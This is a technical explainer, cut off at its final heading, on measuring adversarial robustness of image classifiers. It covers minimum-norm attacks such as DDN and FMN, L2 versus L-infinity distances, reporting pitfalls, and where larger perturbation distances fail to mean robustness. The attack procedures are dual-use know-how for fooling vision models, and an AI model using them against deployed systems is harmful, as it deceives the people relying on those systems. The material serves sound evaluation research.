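Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, describe an attack that can aim for a particular target class. It starts on the other side of the boundary, from a real image that the model already assigns to the target class and that is usually far from the original. A binary search of up to ten steps on the line between the two images finds the boundary, and the attack then moves along it towards the original. Each step solves a small optimisation problem to get as close to the original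 as possible while staying on the estimated boundary, keeping the pixels valid and moving no farther than a set radius. The search stays near the boundary throughout, where Brendel and colleagues expect gradients to be most reliable.

### Adjusting the radius during the search

A third family takes the steps of a fixed-budget attack but changes the budget as it goes. The simplest example is Rony and colleagues' Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), which works only for L2. Its targeted version is:

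1. Start at the original image with a radius ε of 1.
2. If the model gives the current image the label t, multiply ε by 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 1.05.
3. Take a step of length α from the current image, in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy loss for t fastest.
4. Rescale the whole perturbation so that its L2 length is exactly ε.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to 256 levels.
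6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return the closest image that the model labelled t.

The step length α shrinks from 1 to 0.01 during the run. The gradient determines only the perturbation's direction, and its length depends on whether the attack succeeds or fails, so there is no constant c to tune.

Rony and colleagues chose 5% because 100 reductions in a row take ε from 1 to about 0.006, which is small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one level in one colour value. When the search reaches the boundary, it alternates between success and failure. Each pair of steps multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so ε still shrinks by 0.25%.

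*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other norms, including L-infinity. Its attack, FMN, uses the logit gap as its loss instead of cross-entropy. FMN also lets the perturbation be shorter than ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to length ε, which hinders the search in other norms.

Until its first success, FMN sets the radius with a linear estimate. It divides the logit gap by the size of the gap's gradient and adds the result to the current size of the perturbation. The size of the gradient is its length for L2 and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for L-infinity. In the three-class example, the gap to class B is 5 and its gradient is (3, 4), so the first estimate is 5/5 = 1 in L2 and 5/7 in L-infinity. Both estimates are exact because that model is linear. On a real network, the estimate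 only brings the search near the boundary. After the first success, FMN shrinks the radius whenever it succeeds and widens it whenever it fails, by percentages that decrease over the run so that the radius settles.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues made the same change to APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. Their minimum-norm APGD keeps the original's steps but starts from a linear estimate of the distance. It shrinks the radius towards the best perturbation so far after each success and widens it after each failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and returns to its best adversarial example. Scionis and colleagues also built a procedure that divides a fixed amount of computation among several attacks according to how much each one helps. For L-infinity, the smallest resulting package uses 80% of its computation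 for minimum-norm APGD.

### Searching over budgets

A researcher can also use any fixed-budget attack to search for the smallest perturbation that works by running it on the same image with different budgets. Suppose an L-infinity attack succeeds with a budget of 0.1. The researcher next tries 0.05, then 0.025 if that works or 0.075 if it doesn't. Each try halves the range that could contain the smallest successful budget, so seven tries narrow it to a width of less than 0.001.

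A perfect attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, so this search would always converge to the true minimum. A real attack can succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one. With the one-step fast gradient sign method, a larger step may overshoot the region a smaller step would have reached. PGD can get stuck at one budget but not at a slightly smaller one. The search then discards the half of the range that contains the minimum and returns a distance that is too large.

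Carlini and Wagner used a search over ε to compare older L-infinity attacks with their own. On CIFAR-10, the gradient sign method with many small steps found a smaller average distance than their attack for the easiest target (0.0078 against 0.0092). Its average distance was slightly larger for random targets (0.014 against 0.013) and clearly larger for the hardest target (0.023 against 0.019).

### What the search costs

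The repeated runs make the Carlini-Wagner attack very expensive. Rony and colleagues compared it with DDN in untargeted tests on undefended networks:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner: gradients per image | Carlini-Wagner: mean L2 distance | DDN: gradients per image | DDN: mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 1.396 | 100 | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 100 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 0.469 | 300 | 0.375 |

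On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's distance with about 1/500 of the gradients, and on the other two datasets it found smaller perturbations. The distances for random targets on MNIST were also close, at 1.976 for DDN with 100 steps and 1.948 for the full Carlini-Wagner attack. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 steps, it reached the hardest targets on MNIST at most 70% of the time, while DDN always did.

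Comparing the computation used by minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks requires a common unit. Scionis and colleagues count each forward pass (to compute the logits) and each backward pass (to compute the gradient) as one query, so an ordinary gradient step takes two. A 100-step PGD attack therefore takes 200 queries per image at one perturbation budget and 2,000 at ten. DDN with 100 steps also takes about 200, but it returns a distance for each image, and those distances are enough to calculate the success rate at every budget.

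Minimum-norm steps can take longer than PGD steps, which reduces the saving. Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD and FAB, using 100 restarts of each. PGD took 31,900 seconds for five budgets, or about 6,400 seconds per budget, and FAB took 12,093 seconds for all five. At those rates, PGD is faster only for a single budget. They add that PGD could save time by skipping images on which it has already succeeded at a smaller budget.

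The same trade-off holds for packages of attacks. The packages of Scionis and colleagues use between 4,000 and 12,000 queries per image and cover every budget. AutoAttack used between 183 and 7,566 per image at a single budget, depending on the model. It uses few queries on weak models because it stops on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. If AutoAttack averaged 4,000 queries per budget on a fairly robust model, testing ten budgets would take 40,000.

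For a single budget, a specialised attack such as AutoAttack can still be the better choice. At the standard L-infinity budgets, the 12,000-query package matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues kept aside for testing, although the average difference was just 0.2 percentage points. At the standard L2 budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13.

### A found distance is an upper bound

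The distance that any of these attacks returns, called the found distance, is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The attacks stop when they run out of steps or stop improving, which can happen well before they reach the minimum.

The gap can be large and depends on both the model and the attack. Pintor and colleagues ran four targeted L2 attacks, tuning the settings separately for each image. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all four median distances were between 1.03 and 1.09. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, FMN found a median of 1.89 and the Carlini-Wagner attack 6.97, so using only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have overestimated the distance more than threefold. In L-infinity on the same MNIST network, however, the attack of Brendel and colleagues found a smaller median than FMN, 0.355 compared with 0.389.

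Researchers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image, since another attack can lower that figure but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation when they compare two models. They give an established model the full 12,000 queries per image and a new one only 4,000. If the new model already has lower robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, they reject it, because further queries could only lower its accuracy. This result holds only for the attacks they used. The established model's distances are also upper bounds, and a stronger attack might reduce them below the rejected model's.

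## What do average L2 and L-infinity distances each tell us?

L2 distance combines the changes an attack makes to all the values in an image, while L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Suppose one attack changes one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1, and another shifts all 3,072 values by 1/255. The first has a distance of 1 in both norms. The second has an L-infinity distance of 0.004 and an L2 distance of 0.22.

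A small average L-infinity distance means that the attacker doesn't have to change any value by much, but it doesn't show how many values have to change. A small average L2 distance means that the total change is small, but most of that change may be in a few pixels. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L-infinity a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because for a human observer the number of changed pixels matters as well as the largest change.

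### Converting one distance into the other

For a perturbation δ with n entries:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The squared L2 distance is the sum of the squared changes to all n entries, so it is between one and n times the largest squared change. L2 equals L-infinity when only one entry changes and reaches its maximum of √n times L-infinity when every entry changes by the same amount.

Minimal distances obey the same inequality. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the target has no entry larger than its L2 length, so the L-infinity minimum can't exceed the L2 minimum. The smallest L-infinity perturbation has an L2 length of at most √n times its size, so the L2 minimum can't exceed √n times the L-infinity minimum. In the three-class example, √n is about 1.41. The two distances are equal for class C, because only x₁ matters, and the L2 distance is 1.4 times the L-infinity distance for class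 B.

For images, the range is too wide to convert one distance usefully into the other, because √n is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. For random targets on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's average L2 distance was 25 times their average L-infinity distance, and the inequality would have allowed any ratio from 1 to 55.

The usual L-infinity and L2 budgets don't match each other. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues use budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 3 in L2. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of 6.09, about twice the L2 budget. But the L2 budgets also allow changes that the L-infinity budgets rule out. An attacker with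 an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by half its range, about 16 times as much as 8/255.

A result for one norm therefore guarantees little about the other. A CIFAR-10 model that withstands every perturbation up to 0.5 in L2 is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity perturbations only up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. A model that withstands every perturbation up to 8/255 in L-infinity is guaranteed to withstand L2 perturbations only up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

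### Why numbers from different papers often can't be compared

Two papers that both report "L2 distance" may use different units. The table shows one perturbation, a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, measured under five conventions.

| Convention | Value |
|---|---|
| L2, values from 0 to 1 | 1.74 |
| L2, values from 0 to 255 | 443 |
| Root mean square: L2 ÷ √n | 0.031 |
| Mean square: L2² ÷ n | 0.00098 |
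| L2 ÷ number of pixels (1,024) | 0.0017 |

The conversions are simple if a paper states its convention. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) tested the untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same CIFAR-10 network they had used, and reported a median mean square of 0.0000075. Multiplying by 3,072 and taking the square root gives an L2 distance of 0.15, close to the mean of 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the easiest target. The same conversion gives 1.31 for MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner reported 1.36, and 0.14 for Inception v3 on ImageNet, where they reported 0.32. The two papers used different ImageNet images, and one reported a median and the other a mean, but neither paper shows how much of the ImageNet gap these differences explain.

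Both conventions can appear in one paper. In their 2019 paper, Brendel and colleagues write that the accuracy of ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet network, falls to 50% at an L2 perturbation of 0.0000001, a figure they take from the 2017 paper. In their results table, they report a median L2 distance of 0.13 for the same network. If the first figure is read as a mean square over 150,528 values, it corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.12, which is close to 0.13 even though the printed figures differ by a factor of about a million.

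Average L2 distances are hard to compare across image sizes, even when the units match. Carlini and Wagner warn that results for different models are not directly comparable. With random targets, their average L2 distance was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.96 on ImageNet, a difference of less than a factor of two. Because the MNIST images have 784 values and the ImageNet images have 268,203, the root mean square change per value differed by a factor of more than thirty, at about 16 levels out of 255 on MNIST and half a level on ImageNet.

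Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks and divided every L2 distance by the number of pixels, because the networks take images of different sizes. This overcorrects, because it gives networks with larger images lower scores. If two networks each fail when every value in the image changes by s, their L2 distances are s√n, where n is the number of values. After dividing by the number of pixels, a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels would score 25% lower than an equally robust one that takes 224 by 224. Dividing by √n would give both the same score. L-infinity distance needs no such correction, because it is s for both networks.

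Papers also differ in how they treat misclassified images when averaging distances. Su and colleagues leave them out, while Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, count their distance as zero. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network misclassified a fifth of images. If they included those images as zeros in their mean of 0.17, the mean for correctly classified images was about 0.21.

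Which model looks more robust can depend on whether the average excludes misclassified images or counts them as zero. Suppose model 1 classifies 95% of images correctly, with a mean distance of 0.30 on those images, and model 2 classifies 80% correctly, with a mean of 0.34. If misclassified images are excluded, model 2 looks more robust. If they count as zero, the means fall to 0.285 for model 1 and 0.272 for model 2, so model 1 looks more robust.

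### Mean or median

The mean and median minimal distances can both be read off the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Each of the N images adds a strip to the area under the curve, with height 1/N and length equal to the image's minimal distance, so the total area is the mean distance. The median is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%, which for a targeted attack is where the targeted success rate reaches 50%.

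Distances can't go below zero, but they can be very large for a few images that are hard to attack, and these pull the mean up. For example, if ten images have distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 3.0, the mean is 0.53, which is larger than nine of the ten distances, and the median is 0.25. If the last distance were 6.0 instead, the mean would rise to 0.83 and the median would stay the same.

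Schott and colleagues prefer the median for this reason, and because it doesn't require choosing a budget. But the median also ignores how close the most vulnerable images are. If the distances for the two nearest images in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the median would still be 0.25. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on hidden models, adds that a median alone doesn't show the share of attacks that succeeded or the average change a successful attack needed.

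In 2019, Brendel and colleagues followed common practice by reporting median distances for L2 but accuracy at a fixed budget for L-infinity. They chose each L-infinity budget so that the best attack would leave the model with roughly 50% accuracy, which puts the budget near the median distance. The two kinds of result are therefore more similar than they seem.

### Averaging over successes only

An attack that fails on an image returns no distance, and many papers average only the distances from successful attacks. This average can be misleading, as Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven penalties on MNIST shows. One penalty used the gap between class probabilities instead of the gap between logits, and it often failed. The means below cover successful attacks only.

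| Target | Probability gap: success rate | Probability gap: mean L2 | Logit gap: success rate | Logit gap: mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 80% | 4.55 | 100% | 1.94 |
| Random | 44% | 3.22 | 100% | 3.47 |
| Hardest | 18% | 2.93 | 100% | 6.03 |

The logit-gap attack always succeeded, and its mean distance tripled as the targets became harder. The probability-gap attack's mean distance fell from 4.55 to 2.93 over the same targets, probably because it succeeded only on the easiest images when the targets were harder, and the mean counted only successes. Judged by distance alone, the probability gap looks twice as good as the logit gap on the hardest targets, although it failed on 82% of them.

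The same error can make a model look less robust than it is. If a defence stops an attack on all but the most vulnerable images, the mean distance over successful attacks may be lower than without the defence.

Schott and colleagues avoid this by counting every failed attack as an infinite distance and taking the median. In the table above, the median for the probability gap would then be finite for the easiest target and infinite for the other two, which puts the targets in the right order. An infinite median also shows that an attack is too weak to be informative. In their tests against the adversarially trained MNIST network, a one-step L2 attack had an infinite median, while all their L2 attacks together had a median of 1.4.

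A mean distance has to leave out failed attacks, whose distances count as infinite, so a paper that gives a mean should also report the success rate. Leaving out the failures makes little difference when the success rate is close to 100%, as it was for most of the attacks Su and colleagues used to measure distances.

Researchers comparing two conditions can also compute both averages over only the images on which the attack succeeded in both conditions. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does this when it compares how distorted images look under different limits on the attacker. This makes the comparison fair for those images, but it leaves out the harder ones, on which the attack failed in at least one condition.

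### Rankings change with the norm

A defence can raise the distance in one norm and lower it in another. In 2018, Schott and colleagues ran many untargeted attacks on three MNIST networks and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. They also measured L0 distance, the number of pixels an attacker changes.

| Network | Median L-infinity | Median L2 | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
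| Pixels rounded to black or white | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Adversarially trained for L-infinity | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |

Adversarial training quadrupled the L-infinity distance but more than halved the number of pixels an attacker had to change. The small gain in L2 almost disappeared in 2019, when Brendel and colleagues used a stronger attack and found a median L2 distance of 1.15 for the adversarially trained network.

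The results for the network that rounds its input suggest why the two norms give different results. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding removes any change that doesn't move a pixel past the midpoint. This stops an attacker who can make only small changes to each pixel, but hardly affects one who can change a few pixels completely. Schott and colleagues point out that this simple step matched the L-infinity result of adversarial training.

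L2 and L-infinity can also rank networks differently under targeted attacks. Brendel and colleagues also attacked a network trained with defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already shown to add very little robustness. In L-infinity, their targeted attack succeeded on about half the images at a budget of 0.15, whereas it failed on 56% of images against the adversarially trained network even at 0.35. But in L2, the distilled network had the larger median targeted distance, 2.05 compared with 1.70.

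In 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured untargeted distances in four norms for 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. They scored each model by the area under its robustness curve, which equals the mean distance found. They then divided this score by that of a hypothetical model whose distance on each image is the largest found for any real model. The table gives the ranks of six CIFAR-10 models, using the benchmark's labels.

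| Model | Norm used in training | L0 rank | L1 rank | L2 rank | L-infinity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | L-infinity | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best model in L-infinity, C6, is in the bottom half in every other norm. The norm used in training explains much of this. C10 and C11 come from the same paper and share a network design, but C10 was trained on L-infinity perturbations and C11 on L2. C11 ranks far higher in L0, L1 and L2, while C10 ranks higher in L-infinity. C9 was trained on several norms at once, but this did not make it robust in every norm.

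But the training norm can't be the whole explanation. Among the twelve CIFAR-10 models trained only on L-infinity perturbations, C6 ranks first in L-infinity but tenth in L2. Most of these models have similar L2 scores, so small differences determine their order.

The ImageNet rankings change less across norms than the CIFAR-10 rankings, and the same three models are in the top four in every norm. However, all ten ImageNet models were trained on L-infinity perturbations, so the benchmark can't show whether models trained on other norms would rank as differently as those on CIFAR-10. Rankings within a single norm can also change with the perturbation budget.

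### Does a small distance mean an invisible change?

Researchers limit the distance because they want the changed image to look the same to a person. L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity all belong to a family called Lp norms. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

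A small distance isn't necessary for two images to look alike, because people barely notice some changes that produce large L2 and L-infinity distances. Moving a black-and-white checkerboard with one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the full range. Ordinary photographs change less, but *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L-infinity perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts.

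Two images can also be close in L2 distance but show different things. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows an MNIST 7 and 9 with an L2 distance of only 3.21. For the digits he tested, some images of other classes were closer than noisy copies of the same digit under L0, L1 and L2. L-infinity did better here because at least one pixel differed by 0.996 between the 7 and the 9. For comparison with the L2 distance of 3.21, changing every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by one level out of 255 gives an L2 distance of 2.03 but is invisible.

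L-infinity distances are also hard to compare across datasets. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

Even on similar images, perturbations with the same L-infinity budget can differ in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test of four attacks on models that process both images and text, all with a budget of 16 on the 255-level scale. Each of ten participants saw ten images from each attack and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because every image was altered and everyone had to pick half, the percentages measure how visible the attacks are relative to each other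 but not how often people would notice them in ordinary use.

Some researchers therefore add a perceptual measure. A common one is LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower score means a closer match. *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, has average LPIPS scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at L-infinity budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations of 8/255 averaged 0.067, slightly less than the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, but a minority of the perturbations were still visible on close inspection.

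Replacing the norms with such a measure would not solve the problem. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared image measures with human ratings of attacks that have no Lp limit, such as recolouring a picture. Even the best measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and for three of the six attacks it was close to zero. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead uses human judgements during the search, which removes the need for a stand-in but seems impractical for thousands of images and dozens of models.

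Carlini and colleagues accept that Lp limits describe real threats narrowly and imperfectly, but defend them because anyone can compute the distance and check whether an attack stayed within the limit. They add that a model that fails under small Lp perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, though passing the test proves much less. This argument is strongest for very small distances. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed an average L-infinity distance of 0.004, a change of about one level out of 255, which no one could see. The argument is weaker for limits such as 16/255, where the change is often visible, and for attackers who can't set individual pixel values, such as someone who puts a sticker on a road sign.

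## Why is a larger required perturbation read as greater robustness, and where does that reading fail?

If the nearest input that a model assigns to the target class is 0.8 away in L2, an attacker with a budget of 0.7 must fail, whatever their method or knowledge of the model. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it depends only on which class the model assigns to each input.

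Researchers read a larger minimum distance as greater robustness because a model whose minimum distance is larger than another's on every input resists at least as many attacks at every perturbation budget. This reasoning is valid only with the true minimum or a proven lower bound, and the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the minimum.

### The distance for a linear model

When the logits are linear functions of the input, the distance has a simple formula. The logit of class i is wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where wᵢ holds one weight per input entry and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The model's current answer is y, the target is t, and m is the gap between their logits. A perturbation δ reduces this gap by v · δ, where v = w_t − w_y, so the two logits are equal when v · δ = m.

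In L2, v · δ is at most ‖v‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value when δ points in the same direction as v. The smallest perturbation therefore has length:

L2 distance = m ÷ ‖v‖₂

In L-infinity, the attacker may change every entry by up to s. The best choice is to raise the entries with positive weights in v by s and lower those with negative weights by s, which closes the gap by s times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the L1 norm of v, so:

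L-infinity distance = m ÷ ‖v‖₁

Each denominator is the most by which a perturbation of size 1 can close the gap, which is called the dual norm of v. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a gap of 5 and each of the 3,072 entries of v is 0.1 or −0.1. Then ‖v‖₂ is 5.54 and ‖v‖₁ is 307, so the distances are 0.90 in L2 and 0.016 in L-infinity. Changing every colour value by about four levels out of 255 is enough to close the gap, although each change reduces it by only about 0.0016.

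With two classes, these formulas are exact, apart from the limits on valid pixel values. With more classes, the target must outscore all the others, and Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, writes the targeted problem with one inequality per rival class. The formula for y alone then gives a lower bound, which is exact if no third class outscores the target at the resulting input, as in the three-class example above. For an untargeted attack, the smallest value over all wrong classes is exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this value as the distance from the input to the nearest face of the polyhedron formed by inputs that share its original answer.

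Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both m and v by 100, so the distance stays the same. This holds for any network, because the largest logit is still the largest and the boundary doesn't move. The softmax probabilities do change. With two classes, raising the logit gap from 0.05 to 5 raises the leading class's probability from 51% to more than 99%. Two models with identical distances can therefore have very different confidence, so high confidence is no evidence of robustness.

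A test that uses a fixed logit gap is sensitive to the scale of a network's logits. Su and colleagues required the target's logit to lead by 40, and their attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones. Yet when measured by perturbation distance, this network was one of the most vulnerable of the 18 they tested. They explain that the range of logits varies between networks, so a lead of 40 is harder to reach on some than on others.

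### How much carries over to deep networks

The formula for distance assumes linearity, though the argument from distance to safety does not. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that DeepFool reapplies the formula at every step because a single application can be far off on a deep network. Suppose the gap is 2, and the attacker's best path closes it at a rate of 1 per unit of distance for the first half unit and 5 per unit after that. Using the gradient at the start, the formula gives a distance of 2, but the true distance is 0.5 + 1.5/5 = 0.8.

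A safe version divides the gap by the fastest rate at which it can close anywhere in the surrounding region, called a local Lipschitz constant. In the example that rate is 5, so the bound is 2/5 = 0.4, which is correct but only half the true distance. For a linear model the rate is the same everywhere, so the bound is exact. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal lower bounds for individual inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives the bound for an untargeted attack as the smallest ratio of logit gap to Lipschitz constant over all wrong classes.

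That constant is hard to find for a deep network, so the 2018 paper's CLEVER score uses an estimate from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If the estimate is too low, the score can exceed the true distance, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

### A model that always gives the same answer

A classifier that ignores its input gives the same answer under any perturbation. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this constant classifier as the extreme case of robustness to perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a model that always answers "ship" is right on 10% of test images. On those images, its minimal perturbation is infinite and the targeted success rate is zero at every budget.

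Carlini and colleagues therefore tell researchers to report accuracy on unmodified inputs (clean accuracy) alongside any robustness result. Some robustness measures already reflect it. Robust accuracy counts misclassified images as errors, so the constant model scores 10% at every perturbation budget. The model's median distance is zero if misclassified images count as zero, because they make up 90% of the set. Its mean distance is infinite whether or not they count as zero, so the mean does not reflect its low accuracy.

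How much a defence may acceptably reduce accuracy depends on how the defence is used. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild.

### When the true class changes

For each input there is a smallest perturbation that makes people see a different class. A perfect classifier changes its answer at that point, so the perturbation it requires is finite. If a model requires a larger one, it keeps its old answer for some inputs that now show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, because a model can have it and still be accurate on ordinary images.

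They made such inputs from 100 MNIST test digits. For each digit, a program found a similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the L-infinity budget allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

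| L-infinity budget | Made by program: new digit | Made by hand: new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published defence was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program made at that budget, the defended model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right for every perturbation within the budget, and the human labellers often disagreed with that label.

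Undefended models did better on this test. Of the program's images at a budget of 0.3 that changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. That comparison uses only about 20 images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at several budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

All the networks in the main comparison classified 99% of ordinary digits correctly. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set has few of the in-between shapes that would reveal the problem. A model can also use features that work only on such tidy data. For example, the number of bright pixels is probably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well on MNIST and remains predictive under L-infinity changes of 0.4.

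The network that rounds pixels to black or white had a median L-infinity distance of 0.34 in the tests by Schott and colleagues, but it has the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images that people read as different digits but that become identical after rounding, so the network has to give both the same answer.

A larger distance means greater robustness only up to the point where the true class changes. Jacobsen and colleagues advise researchers to set perturbation budgets carefully, and note that one budget may not suit every image because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes, so copying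 the label of the nearest known example would always give the right answer.

On ImageNet, an L2 perturbation of 19, much larger than the customary budget of 3, replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. But on CIFAR-10, some images lose their original class within the customary L-infinity budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, then gave the 2,629 images it got wrong to three members of their team and to the language model GPT-4. They judged an image still valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels.

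In 39% of those 727 cases, the network and most of the labellers made the same wrong choice, so the attack had changed the image into a recognisable object of another class. Leaving out all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three labellers, all from one research team.

### Distances that are too large to be possible

Some reported distances are impossible, regardless of how the images look to people. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey. The model assigns that grey image to one class, so every image it assigns to another class has an untargeted distance of at most 0.5. Carlini and colleagues conclude that no model can beat random guessing when changes of that size are allowed.

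MNIST also has an L2 ceiling. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median untargeted distance above 9 isn't feasible for an accurate model. A targeted distance has a looser ceiling, which is the distance to the nearest image that the model assigns to the chosen class.

These ceilings reveal only gross mistakes, since distances are usually far below them, but such mistakes do occur. Sridhar studied a model that scores a bird photograph on 312 concepts, such as a striped wing, and then picks one of 15 species with a linear classifier. The distances measure changes to these scores, not to pixels. A new training penalty raised the reported L2 distance from 0.46 to 4,249.

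Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so no two valid sets of scores can be more than √312, or 17.7, apart. If a correctly classified bird were farther than that from the nearest boundary, the classifier would assign every photograph the same species. The model was right on 61.6% of photographs, so 4,249 can't be the distance to its decision boundary. The error may come from the formula, because one of Sridhar's two versions finds a perturbation that gives all the other classes the same score, just below the target's, and this perturbation can be far longer than one that only reaches the target.

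Clean accuracy was 72.2% without the penalty and more than ten percentage points lower for the model with the very large distance. In the abstract, Sridhar reports a loss of about 2%, which matches a milder setting with a reported distance of 14.3.

### Changes that the norm doesn't cover

A distance measured in one norm covers only perturbations that are small in that norm. Suppose someone puts a sticker over 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, changing the colour values there by half their range on average. The sticker covers only 5% of the picture, but its L2 distance is at least 43, far above the usual budget of 3. A model can therefore withstand every perturbation within the budget and still fail on the sticker. It can also fail on the small rotations and shifts mentioned above.

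For a defence meant to improve robustness in general, Carlini and colleagues recommend three further tests on images: random rotations and shifts, common corruptions that imitate changes in real use, and random noise of increasing strength. Developers must not train on these tests. Rotations and shifts are few enough to try exhaustively, so the search finds a model's errors even if its gradients are misleading. Adversarially robust models also tend to withstand random noise better than ordinary ones.

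A larger required perturbation also does not mean that a model sorts images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four ImageNet models trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and states this conclusion in its title.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

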